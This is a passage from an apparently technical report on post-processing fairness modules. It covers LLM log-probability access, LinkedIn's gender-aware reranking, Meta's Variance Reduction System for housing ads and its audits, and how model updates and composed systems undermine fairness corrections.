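The Claude entry comes from Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which states that the interface ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves the field empty. The evidence on Gemini is less formal. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing values were a bug and was told that their absence was intended for all 3.X models.

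Access can also end without much warning. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer describes a working Gemini classifier whose requests began failing from one day to the next. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that several GPT-5 models returned the chosen token's log probability but gave an error when asked for two or more candidates, a fault that later disappeared for at least one of them. The chosen token's probability is nearly enough for a yes-or-no question, because the other answer has most of the remaining probability, but it is far from enough when there are 28 occupations to choose from.

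Xian and colleagues suggest two substitutes but didn't test them. The first is to ask the model how confident it is. *CLSGen* (2026) warns that stated confidence tends to be too high. Recalibration can correct that, but the module can't separate very different applicants if the model answers "90%" for all of them. A company also can't reuse its old recalibration, because a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

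The other substitute is to ask the same question several times and count the answers. Ten answers allow only 11 different scores, and for an applicant with a true score of 50% the standard error is 16 percentage points. Such coarse scores produce many ties, so the lender again has to draw lots. With three questions per case, ten repetitions require 30 queries per case, or 120,000 for the 4,000 Adult records. The Claude interface returns one answer per request, so a company would have to send each query separately.

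Several queries can also yield a finer score than a count. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) describes asking for a confidence score with each of ten paraphrased prompts, or for each of ten narrower questions about the case, and using all ten numbers as inputs. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes the simpler method of averaging the stated confidence over repeated answers. Either method could provide the input to a fairness module and would take roughly as many queries as counting.

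For models that reason before they answer, repeating the whole process captures uncertainty that the log probability of the last token would miss. The reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model reaches the final letter, so that letter's probability may be close to 100% even if a second attempt would end differently. A company that finds repetition too expensive can run a model with public weights on its own machines. This gives it access to every log probability and the embeddings, which makes in-processing possible again.

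## Fairness modules in production at LinkedIn and Meta

LinkedIn Recruiter is a search tool for companies that want to hire. A recruiter might search for sales associates in Anchorage, and the system ranks the matching members by how likely each is to lead to a successful hire. In 2018 LinkedIn tested a fairness module that reorders these lists taking gender into account, then switched it on for every Recruiter user. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) explains how the module works.

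The module aims to make the gender mix of the results match that of everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria. If 40% of the sales associates in Anchorage are women, about 40% of the first 10, 25 or 100 results should be women too. Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who meets the criteria as qualified, so matching this mix is roughly a form of equal opportunity. The module therefore also preserves any skew in the criteria.

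### Reordering a list of candidates

Let $p$ be a group's target share. Among the first $k$ results, the group should have at least $pk$ members rounded down and at most $pk$ rounded up. The algorithm, called DetGreedy, fills one position at a time:

1. If any group is about to fall below its minimum, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups in that situation.
2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

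Suppose the target is 40% women, the best men score 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.90, and the best women score 0.89 and 0.86.

| Position | Women required so far | Ranked by score alone | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | Man, 0.91 | Woman, 0.89 |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | Man, 0.90 | Man, 0.91 |
| 5 | 2 | Woman, 0.89 | Woman, 0.86 |

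The man who scored 0.90 drops from fourth place to sixth. The order within each gender stays the same, as it does with group thresholds.

Geyik and colleagues proved that DetGreedy always meets the minimums with up to three groups, as long as each group has enough candidates. With four groups, it can fail. Suppose the target shares are 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%, and the two small groups have the highest scorers. Those groups take the first two positions, but both large groups need a candidate in the top three, and only one place is left. The researchers also designed a version that can revise earlier positions and never fails in this way, but it reduced ranking quality more in simulations. LinkedIn chose DetGreedy because it was simple and the module only had to handle gender. A company that wanted to balance gender and age together would have more than three groups and might need the other version.

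LinkedIn ranks candidates in two passes and runs the fairness module after each. The first pass discards most matches, so correcting only after the second pass could not bring back women whom the first had dropped.

### The effect on searches and messages

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed reordered lists to a random half of several hundred thousand Recruiter users and ordinary lists to the rest.

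| Measure | Ordinary ranking | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew against the worst-off gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent by recruiters | – | Within 1%, no significant change |
| Messages that candidates accepted | – | Within 1%, no significant change |

A search counts as representative if every gender meets its minimum at every position. Skew is the logarithm of the ratio of a group's actual share to its target share, so a skew of zero means the two are equal.

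The first two rows mainly confirm that the module worked as designed, since it enforces the same minimums that the measure checks. The remaining 5% of searches probably had too few candidates of one gender. The rows on messages are more informative, because recruiters could have responded to the new lists by contacting fewer people. They didn't, so the change did little or no harm to the measures LinkedIn reported. But those rows give totals for all candidates, so they don't show whether women received more messages or jobs than before, which is presumably why a company would want representative lists.

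The targets also depend on LinkedIn's inferences about members' gender, with the risks of error described earlier for inferred groups.

### Why LinkedIn built a separate service

Geyik and colleagues gave practical reasons for correcting a ranking model's output instead of changing how it is trained. The same service works with any ranking model, so LinkedIn could reuse it across models and products. Adding it to the existing system was also easier than changing the features or the training algorithm.

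The third reason is that LinkedIn applies other rules after the model ranks candidates, such as removing those who already work at the recruiter's company. These rules can change the gender mix of a list even if the model's ranking was balanced. In-processing can't correct for these changes because they happen after the model has finished, but a module at the end of the pipeline can.

They described post-processing as a "fail-safe" that complements rather than replaces efforts to reduce bias in training. Improvements made during training may not last, because other features often reveal gender and both models and features change over time. If an engineer adds a feature that favours men, post-processing still enforces the target mix.

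### Correcting for position in a ranking

DetGreedy sets the make-up of a list without learning from how people respond to it. A module that aims for equal opportunity based on real responses must also account for people responding more to items near the top. Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020) developed a method at LinkedIn that does this, described in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*.

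Their module replaces each person's score with its percentile among the scores of people in the same group who got a positive response, such as an invitation to connect. A score higher than 70% of those scores becomes 0.7. People with positive responses then have the same distribution of scores in every group, so equal opportunity holds at every cutoff. This is useful in a ranking, which has no single cutoff.

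Position distorts the records of positive responses, though. Let $w_j$ be the chance that someone who would get a positive response in position 1 also gets one in position $j$. In the researchers' simulation, $w_{15}$ was 0.25. Suppose a group has 200 people who would all be invited if they appeared in position 1. The half with high scores appear there, and the half with low scores appear in position 15. The records then show 100 invitations for high scorers and only 25 for low scorers. A low scorer's percentile should be as high as 0.5, but it is 0.2 when calculated from the records.

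The module corrects this by counting each positive response in position $j$ as $1/w_j$ responses. The 25 invitations count four times each, which restores the 100. This assumes that position has the same effect on everyone, and that a person who would not be invited when listed first would not be invited when listed lower down either.

To estimate $w_j$, Nandy and colleagues calculated the ratio of response rates in each pair of neighbouring positions, after reweighting the records so that the scores in both positions had the same distribution. Multiplying these ratios from the top of the list down to position $j$ gives $w_j$. This method avoids shuffling recommendations at random, which would make them worse for users. On 5 million simulated records, a laptop took 7 seconds to estimate the position effects and 9 seconds to fit the module. A second version, for equalized odds, moves some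 scores at random between 100 intervals and took 100 seconds to fit.

The researchers tested both versions on a live system that suggests people to connect with. The groups were infrequent and frequent users rather than men and women. Infrequent users appear less often in the training data, so a model can serve them poorly, and the system then collects even less data about them.

| Module | Invitations sent to infrequent users | Invitations they accepted | Frequent users |
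|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | +5.72% | +4.85% | No significant change |
| Equalized odds | +2.77% | +2.26% | No significant change |

Nandy and colleagues concluded that the module had improved the recommendations overall. This is plausible because members can send more invitations when they see more people they know, so one group can gain without the other losing. Job offers and loans are often limited in number, so a module that moves them between groups is less likely to leave everyone at least as well off. The result also provides little evidence about how the module would affect groups defined by sex or race.

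### Meta's settlement over housing ads

A recruiter's search produces a finished list that a module can reorder. But an online ad gains its audience one view at a time, over thousands of auctions, so Meta had to design a module that adjusts the audience while the ad is running.

Meta built its fairness module under legal pressure. In June 2022 the US government sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that Facebook's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to choose who saw housing ads. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a court approved a settlement on June 27. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Act, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

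*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS). An advertiser chooses targeting criteria, such as a region, and everyone who meets them is eligible to see the ad. VRS is meant to make the mix of sex and estimated race among people who see the ad resemble the mix in the eligible audience.

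An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. For each group $g$, let $d_g$ be the group's share of this ad's impressions. Let $e_g$ be its share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that eligible people received over the past 30 days. The ad's variance, which is not the statistical quantity of the same name, is

$$\text{variance}=\frac12\sum_g|e_g-d_g|.$$

If women account for 55% of the eligible impressions but only 43% of the ad's impressions, the variance is 12%. Moving 12 of every 100 impressions from men to women would reduce it to zero.

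### How the system adjusts bids

Whenever a user is about to see an ad, the ads that could fill the space compete in an auction. Each ad's total bid combines what the impression is worth to the advertiser with an estimate of the user's experience. VRS leaves the models that produce these figures alone and multiplies the advertiser's part:

$$\text{total bid}=\text{advertiser bid}\times\text{VRS multiplier}+\text{quality bid}$$

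Suppose a housing ad has an advertiser bid of 4 and a quality bid of 1, for a total of 5. It would lose to the best competing ad, which has a total of 5.6. Multiplying the housing ad's advertiser bid by 1.2 raises its total to 5.8, so it wins.

The system works in a loop:

1. Count a batch of the ad's impressions by group and add random noise to the counts.
2. Compare the running totals with the eligible audience to see which groups have received too few impressions.
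3. When an eligible user appears, decide whether showing her the ad would reduce the variance.
4. Adjust the bid, run the auction as usual and return to step 1 once a new batch is complete.

Meta uses the sex that users report. It doesn't record race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas. It adds noise to the counts of impressions in each group, which makes it hard to work out an individual's group but also makes the counts less accurate. If each batch holds 100 impressions and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a group's share is uncertain by 10 percentage points after one batch. After 100 batches, the noise has grown to only 100 in 10,000 impressions, or one percentage point. The correction is therefore less reliable for ads with few impressions.

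### Learning whom to favour without group labels

The controller, which makes the decision in step 3, never receives the user's sex or race. Its inputs are a list of numbers summarising the user's activity on Meta's platforms and the groups the ad has underserved so far. This makes VRS attribute-blind at decision time, whereas LinkedIn's module requires each candidate's gender.

Meta trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For each batch, the reward is the number of impressions that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to the others. If women are underserved and a batch of 100 includes 55 women and 45 men, the reward is 10. A neural network assigns each user in the batch a value for their contribution to the reward, and training adjusts the network until these values add up to the reward.

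Each user's true contribution is either $+1$ or $-1$. If the activity summary implies a probability $q$ that she belongs to an underserved group, the best prediction is

$$q\cdot(+1)+(1-q)\cdot(-1)=2q-1.$$

The controller raises the bid when this value is positive, that is, when $q$ is above one half. So the network has learned to predict group membership from behaviour without being given any individual's label.

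Separate controllers handle sex and race, and the system raises a bid only if both signal an increase. In one version, it lowers every bid it doesn't raise. If an ad has been shown too little to both women and black users, that version could lower the bid for a black man, because the controller for sex wouldn't signal an increase for a man.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested VRS for two weeks on live traffic. They counted the ads with a variance above 10% and measured how much VRS reduced their share:

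| Version | Sex: simulation / live | Race: simulation / live |
|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% / 54% | 51% / 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% / 76% | 68% / 54% |

The system worked considerably less well in practice than in simulation. The researchers attribute this to the demands of running it on live traffic and to the simulator's simplified auctions. The results for race were weaker, possibly because race was estimated with errors or because members of a small group are hard to recognise from their activity. The tests measured disparity but not what advertisers paid or how many people saw the ads.

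### Targets and compliance reports

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets Meta had to meet by the end of that year, and named the consultancy Guidehouse as independent reviewer. Guidehouse reviewed Meta's results every four months. The table shows the required and actual share of housing ads within each limit, for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

| Limit on variance | Target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
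|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

The last column comes from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in October, and the column before it comes from the March report of the same title. Meta had also met lower interim targets in the first report, in which Guidehouse reported that 89.7% of ads were within the 10% limit for sex and 77.2% for race.

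Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly in both 2024 reports, so Meta did the arithmetic correctly. But Guidehouse worked from totals for each ad that Meta supplied, and it tested Meta's methods on invented data because it had no records of individual users. Meta had also proposed Guidehouse for the job, with the Justice Department's consent.

The reports found problems with how Meta measures variance. Meta estimates the eligible audience from a sample of users, and in late 2023 about one in ten samples contained less than three quarters of the users Meta had requested. Measured variance also depends on how certain a race estimate must be before Meta assigns someone to a group. Meta also replaces negative counts with zero after adding noise, which can make the variance of small ads look lower than it is. Guidehouse judged Meta's choices reasonable and calculated that the sampling problem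 was too small to change the outcome, though Meta met one of its race targets in late 2023 by only 1.3 percentage points.

### How Meta could meet the targets without widening access

The reviewer had to check whether Meta met the targets, not whether they were the right ones. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the targets leave three gaps.

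The targets are based on impressions, not the number of people reached. If 100 men each see a housing ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women each receive half the impressions. If the eligible audience is also evenly split, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women saw the ad.

They also give every ad the same weight, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Up to 19% of ads are allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. A company could therefore comply by correcting only the smaller ads and leaving most impressions as they were.

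Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta did this, and Guidehouse's figures contain no evidence of it. In mid-2024, 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10% limit for race, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. But this comparison can't show how often the very largest ads met the limit.

Finally, Meta could meet the targets by levelling down, that is, by showing an ad to fewer men without showing it to more women.

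Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, adds that VRS covers only sex and race, not disability, national origin, or discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. The explainer otherwise draws on the study by Imana and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence.

### What paired ads showed

To measure the effect of VRS from outside Meta, Imana and colleagues bought the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once without the label. Meta doesn't allow housing ads without the label, so they advertised other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, which list race and sex, and had equal numbers of black and white men and women. With six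 ads, two attributes and three audiences, they had 36 pairs.

VRS reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without VRS, so there was less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up from the average audience of the ads with VRS switched on. This favours VRS somewhat, because those ads will naturally be close to their own average. However, the estimate (42% black, 45% male) was close to the make-up of the voters Meta had matched to accounts (43% black, 45% male).

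For the same budget, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average than ads without it, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less when VRS was on, which is an example of levelling down. Advertisers can't see the multipliers or how much they add to the cost.

These figures come from small, one-day campaigns and may not hold for large ones. The two ads in each pair went to different audiences to keep them from competing, so some differences could come from other advertisers' bids. The housing label might also affect an ad's delivery in ways other than through VRS.

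Imana and colleagues then tried splitting each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for black men, black women, white men and white women. This reached more people than VRS in nearly all comparisons, and at a lower cost. The researchers conclude that the extra cost comes from Meta's design and that fairness doesn't require it. But their alternative had an advantage because it used each person's race and sex directly, while Meta designed VRS to work without that information. The settlement also bars Meta from giving housing advertisers targeting options related to protected characteristics, so Meta would have to split the budgets itself, using its own estimates of race. Errors in those estimates would probably reduce the benefit.

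The paper includes no response from Meta.

### When court oversight was due to end

The settlement provided for court oversight until June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether oversight ended then, or whether Meta has since kept, changed or switched off VRS.

Job and credit ads give some indication of how the system performs without a court-set target. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad three times under each label. Black users made up 60% to 65% of the audience without a label and 43% to 44% with the housing label, close to their share of the eligible audience. With the job and credit labels they made up 55% to 60%, so VRS corrected only a small part of the skew. This is one ad with three repetitions, but it suggests that the reduction for housing ads depended on the targets as well as the software. Meta could remove the correction easily, since setting every multiplier to 1 would restore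 the original auction without retraining any ad-ranking models.

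## When the base predictor changes or is combined with others

A fairness module is fitted to one set of scores, so it can stop working when those scores change, even if the module stays the same. Suppose the lender with the three score bands keeps its equal opportunity correction fixed. It accepts everyone who scores at least 0.6, plus 70% of the people in group B who score between 0.3 and 0.6. On the original scores, the second part of the rule applies to the 300 people in B's 0.4 band, 120 of whom repay. The full rule gives B a true positive rate of 73.9%, almost the same as A's 74.1%.

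The vendor then releases a better model that splits this band into 150 people at 0.7 and 150 at 0.1. The new scores are still calibrated, since 105 of the first 150 repay and 15 of the second 150 do. But nobody in group B now scores between 0.3 and 0.6, so the correction does nothing. B's true positive rate rises to 80.3%, and group A is now at a disadvantage. A different update could split the band into 150 people at 0.55 and 150 at 0.25. These scores would also be calibrated, but the lender would accept only 70% of the first 150, and B's true positive rate would fall to 66.0%.

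| B's 0.4 band after the update | B's true positive rate | B's false positive rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.9% | 24.8% | 75.4% |
| Half at 0.7, half at 0.1 | 80.3% | 12.7% | 80.5% |
| Half at 0.55, half at 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.0% | 78.0% |

Accuracy rises in both cases, so a lender that tracked only accuracy would consider either update a success. After the first update, a refitted module would work in the opposite direction. To restore equal opportunity with the least loss of accuracy, it would reject about a fifth of the people in B who score 0.7. A drift monitor like Narla's could detect the new gap, but only after the lender had used the updated model for a while.

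Updates can also change the gap that a module has to correct. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed clinical models that predict readmission, death and pneumonia. As the models aged, the difference in accuracy between male and female patients grew for all three. Updating brought the gap back to near its original size for readmission, reduced its growth for death and had no effect for pneumonia.

A fairness correction can still work after the applicants change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) covers the case where the share of a group that repays changes, but repayers and defaulters within the group look the same as before. Equal opportunity and equalized odds still hold in this case because each error rate is measured only among people with the same outcome, but statistical parity does not. If a lender approves 77% of repayers and 27% of defaulters, and a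 group's repayment rate rises from 33% to 43%, its approval rate rises by five percentage points. The paper gives formulas for predicting this change from estimates of the new repayment rates.

### Two corrections at once

The vendor may also add a fairness correction of its own. Suppose it raises the scores of a random 70% of B's 0.4 band to 0.6. With a single cutoff of 0.6, this would bring B's true positive rate to 73.9%, just as the lender's module did. But if the lender keeps its module, it also accepts 70% of the 90 people still at 0.4. B's rate then rises to 81.6%, and accuracy falls to 74.8%. If the vendor instead raises the whole band to 0.6, B's rate becomes 84.8%, but this change would overshoot even without the module.

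A correction added to the score can also be applied twice. If the vendor adds 20 points and the lender's module adds another 20, an applicant who started at 585 ends up with 625 and passes the cutoff of 620, which neither correction alone would have allowed.

The lender can avoid this by measuring the gap in the vendor's new scores before applying its module. It can then switch the module off if the gap has closed, or refit the module to the new scores if part of the gap remains.

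Refitting doesn't guarantee that two corrections will beat one. *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) tested nine fairness methods and 50 combinations of them on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. In each combination, each method after the first took the previous one's output as input. When results were averaged across nine fairness measures, two methods usually did better than one, but a single method did better in 44% of the comparisons. Three methods did no better than two, and they had worse accuracy or F1 score (another measure of predictive performance) in 75% of comparisons.

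The last step mattered a great deal. One combination of pre-processing and in-processing ranked among the best when followed by a method that reverses uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, but among the worst when followed by a correction for equalized odds. Ghai and colleagues used default settings throughout, so some of these differences may come from poor tuning. Their nine measures also conflict, so no combination could do well on all of them.

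### Moving a module to another language model

Reusing a module on a new model can be better than no correction. In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, the toxicity module still narrowed the gap after being moved from PaLM 2 S to PaLM 2 L, though performance fell further.

The module could be transferred because its input came from the public embedding model, so it could produce a correction for any comment, whichever language model had scored it. The correction is useful only if the new model makes mistakes similar to the original model's.

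Suppose the old model scores harmless comments about Muslims at 60%, and the module lowers this to 39%, as in the earlier example. If the new model scores these comments at 45%, they are already below the 50% cutoff and don't need the correction. But the module also lowers the new model's score for a toxic comment about Muslims from 65% to 44%, so the system no longer flags it.

The researchers suggest that developers might one day train universal modules for any language model that exposes its scores. Their evidence for this is thin, because they tested only one transfer between two models of the same family, on one dataset. They also compared the transferred module with the same module on PaLM 2 S, not with one fitted to PaLM 2 L, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance a company would regain by refitting.

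### Auditing a model that keeps changing

An audit can take months, and by the time it ends the company may have replaced the model. One earlier approach required the new model to give the same answers as the old one on the cases the auditor had checked. But so many cases were needed that matching them determined nearly the whole model, so the company could change very little about it.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, require only that the statistical parity gap stay the same. The company tells the auditor which family of models it may switch to. The auditor uses a sample of the old model's decisions to estimate the gap and look for models in that family with the same gap. In a weak audit, the auditor needs to find only one such model, while in a strong audit the auditor must identify them all.

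This can take less information than learning the model, because many different decisions produce the same gap. For example, a model can approve or reject three people, two from one group and one from the other, in eight ways, but these produce only five different gaps in approval rates. Ajarra and Basu define a measure of complexity, the SP dimension, that counts only differences that affect statistical parity. They prove that a weak audit is possible exactly when the family's SP dimension is finite. If the family can fit any pattern of answers on arbitrarily many cases, neither type of audit is possible.

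For a finite family of models, the number of cases their bound gives for a weak audit quadruples when the auditor halves the permitted error. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so going from a thousand models to a million increases it by a little over half at 95% confidence.

The paper tests the method on COMPAS and school data, replacing a logistic regression with either a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled cases, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 on the school data. Both figures seem inconsistent with the paper's statement that the error stayed below its tolerance of 0.5 points.

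In a two-stage pipeline, the audit has to cover the base predictor and the module together. When the update splits group B's 0.4 band into 0.55 and 0.25, the vendor's model still gives 50% of group A and 20% of group B a score of at least 0.6, so statistical parity at that cutoff is unchanged. But B's approval rate after the lender's correction falls from 41% to 30.5%, and the gap with A more than doubles.

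Another way to audit an update is to run the old and new models on the same labelled cases and compare their gaps. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) used simulations to test how reliable the resulting margins of error are. In one setting, they ran 2,000 audits of true positive rates with 1,250 cases per reporting period. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true change 92.2% of the time with one standard method of calculation and 84.6% of the time with another, so the second method missed the true change about three times as often as its stated confidence implies.

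### Fair components in an unfair system

A fair model can become part of an unfair system even if nobody updates anything. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example with two equally qualified groups. Everyone in the first group has a 75% chance of acceptance. In the second group, half are certain to be accepted and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%.

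Now suppose everyone applies twice, with independent decisions, and needs only one acceptance. In the first group, the chance of at least one acceptance is $1-0.25^2$, or 93.75%. In the second, half still have a 100% chance and the other half have $1-0.5^2$, or 75%, so the group's average is 87.5%. Each decision satisfies equal opportunity, but the groups' overall chances of acceptance differ by 6.25 percentage points.

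Dwork and Ilvento don't regard this gap as a serious injustice, because the second application brings everyone's chances closer together. An institution could remove the gap by giving everyone in both groups the same chance, but it would have to ignore useful information about who is better qualified.

Competition between systems can do more harm. Suppose a job advertiser bids for half of all qualified men and half of all qualified women. A seller of household goods independently bids for 20% of the men and 60% of the women, and always wins when both bid. The job ad reaches 40% of the men but only 20% of the women, even though the job advertiser bid equally for both. Dwork and Ilvento proved that this problem can arise for practically any two tasks, whatever rule decides between competing bids.

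Their simplest remedy is to choose one of the advertisers at random for each user and let only that advertiser decide whether to show an ad. The other advertiser's preferences then cannot affect the result, but both advertisers show fewer ads.

### Correcting the parts or the whole

A module at the end of the pipeline can correct disparities that arise from combining predictors. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem using a system that ranks books by multiplying the chance of a click by a predicted rating.

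| Author | Chance of a click | Predicted rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Ranking by either component alone puts the non-white authors first and last and the white authors second and third. Ranking by the product of the two components puts the white authors in the top two places. A developer would find no gap between the groups to correct in either component, but a module like LinkedIn's could reorder the final list so that the groups alternate.

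Wang and colleagues agree that post-processing avoids the composition problem, but they object that systems often don't know people's groups when they make decisions. Later attribute-blind modules, such as FRAPPÉ's, partly address this objection.

They also found that the book example is a worst case. On several datasets, including one from a large production recommender system, making each component fair separately achieved most of the fairness they wanted in the final ranking, but correcting any single component was not enough.

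Correcting only the final output can also hide unfairness to a subgroup. In Dwork and Ilvento's advertising example, the job advertiser could raise its bids for women until men and women saw the ad equally often. If the household seller bids most for new mothers, the extra job ads would go mainly to other women. The gap between men and women would close, but new mothers would still rarely see the job ad.

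*Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (Atwood, Tian and colleagues, 2023) studies content filters that hide a comment if any one of several classifiers flags it. Even if each classifier has equal error rates across groups, the filter may not, because its error rates also depend on how much the classifiers' mistakes overlap. If three classifiers each wrongly flag 4% of harmless comments about a group, the filter hides 4% of those comments when the mistakes all coincide and 12% when none overlap.

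The researchers trained separate classifiers for toxicity, insults and identity attacks. They compared applying the MinDiff penalty to each of these classifiers with applying it to a single classifier trained to predict whether a comment had any of the three problems. For all four groups they examined, applying it to each classifier gave better predictions at the same level of fairness.

This is evidence that in-processing works better when applied to the component classifiers than to the system as a whole. The comparison didn't include a module that corrects the combined output of finished classifiers. The component classifiers also learned from three separate labels per comment, which may explain part of their advantage.

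Correcting every part can take a lot of computation, though. Atwood and colleagues also worked on a filter in commercial use. Filters of this kind can have between 10 and 1,000 rules, each with its own classifier. Ordinary MinDiff needs extra data for every pair of rule and group, which made training too slow to run. Their faster version uses one set of harmless examples for all the rules and handles one group at a time. It lowered the ratio of false positive rates by 35% for one minority group and 17% for another. Training ran at 86% of its original speed, and predictive performance fell by 4%. A module on the final output would not need a separate penalty for every rule, but Atwood and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison.

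### A fairness constraint inside the base model

A vendor can also build fairness into the base model before a customer adapts it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) examines how this limits the customer. The customer in this study has more access than a lender that buys scores, because it keeps the features the base model computes and trains a new final layer on them.

In their theorem, the base model's score is a weighted sum of these features, and the customer chooses new weights $r$. Let $\varepsilon_p$ be the most that the base model's average score changes per unit of change in a sensitive attribute, and let $\varepsilon_v$ be the same quantity for the customer's model. The customer also wants its scores to depend little on a second attribute, and $\eta_v$ measures how much they do. Then

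$$\frac{\varepsilon_v}{\varepsilon_p}\,C_5\;\le\;\lVert r\rVert\;\le\;\eta_v\,C_6.$$

$\lVert r\rVert$ is the overall size of the new weights. The customer can undo the vendor's constraint by letting $\varepsilon_v$ grow. But if the vendor made $\varepsilon_p$ very small, this requires large weights, while the customer's own fairness goal keeps them small. The customer may therefore have to give up some accuracy or part of its own fairness goal. The theorem shows that undoing the constraint involves a tradeoff, but not how large it is, because the factors $C_5$ and $C_6$ depend on the features and the weights.

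Hopkins and colleagues then trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds. The sensitive attribute was the background, water or land. They trained base models with penalties of different strengths for statistical parity, equal false positive rates or equalized odds. They then retrained each base model's final layer with the customer's choice of penalty and strength.

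The customer's trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness got worse as the vendor's constraint got stronger. The vendor's choice of constraint type affected the curve more than the customer's did. Using the same type for both gave no consistent advantage, so a customer that wants equal false positive rates can't assume that a base model trained for that goal will give better results.

The trade-off was steeper for statistical parity than for equal false positive rates, as we would expect from the data. Two thirds of the pictures with a water background show water birds, compared with half of those with a land background, so even a perfect classifier would have a statistical parity gap of 17 percentage points.

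The experiment used one small type of network and one dataset, with backgrounds in place of groups of people, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Hopkins and colleagues stress that they are not arguing against building fairness into base models. A vendor that ignores fairness is also making a design choice, and its customers have to deal with the consequences.

These results can be reconciled with those of Cruz and Hardt, who undid the effect of fairness methods on decisions and found that some of the resulting models were the most accurate of all. Cruz and Hardt picked the best of 1,000 models in each evaluation, which would have excluded any whose scores the constraint had damaged. A customer usually has to take the one model its vendor supplies.

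## When a vendor builds the model and its customer corrects it

A vendor usually chooses the features, the outcome that the model predicts and the training data. The deploying organisation sees only the scores, but it has to answer for the decisions it makes with them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' limits but not how customers will use the models, and that users may never learn about those limits. For example, a lender knows who repaid and may hold group labels that the vendor has never seen, but it can't tell what lowered an applicant's score.

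A fairness module seems to suit this arrangement because the customer can fit one with little help from the vendor. McConvey and colleagues tested this idea on records from a public college in Ontario, in the study where they had to leave out xOrder because of its running time.

### A college that cannot change its model

Colleges use early warning systems to identify new students who may not finish their programs, so that advisors can contact them. The Ontario college had bought a platform that automatically builds models for such systems. Staff could add features, but they couldn't change the algorithm the platform selected and saw little of how the platform prepared the data.

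The researchers couldn't run their corrections on the vendor's model either, so they built a replica. They trained gradient-boosted trees, the same broad type of model that the platform had selected, on the college's own data. The data covered 168,550 students at the start of their first semester, 97,599 domestic and 70,951 international. They used half of the records for training, a quarter for calibrating the scores and fitting the corrections, and the last quarter (42,138 students) for testing. After training the replica, they allowed themselves to use its scores in the corrections but not to inspect or retrain it.

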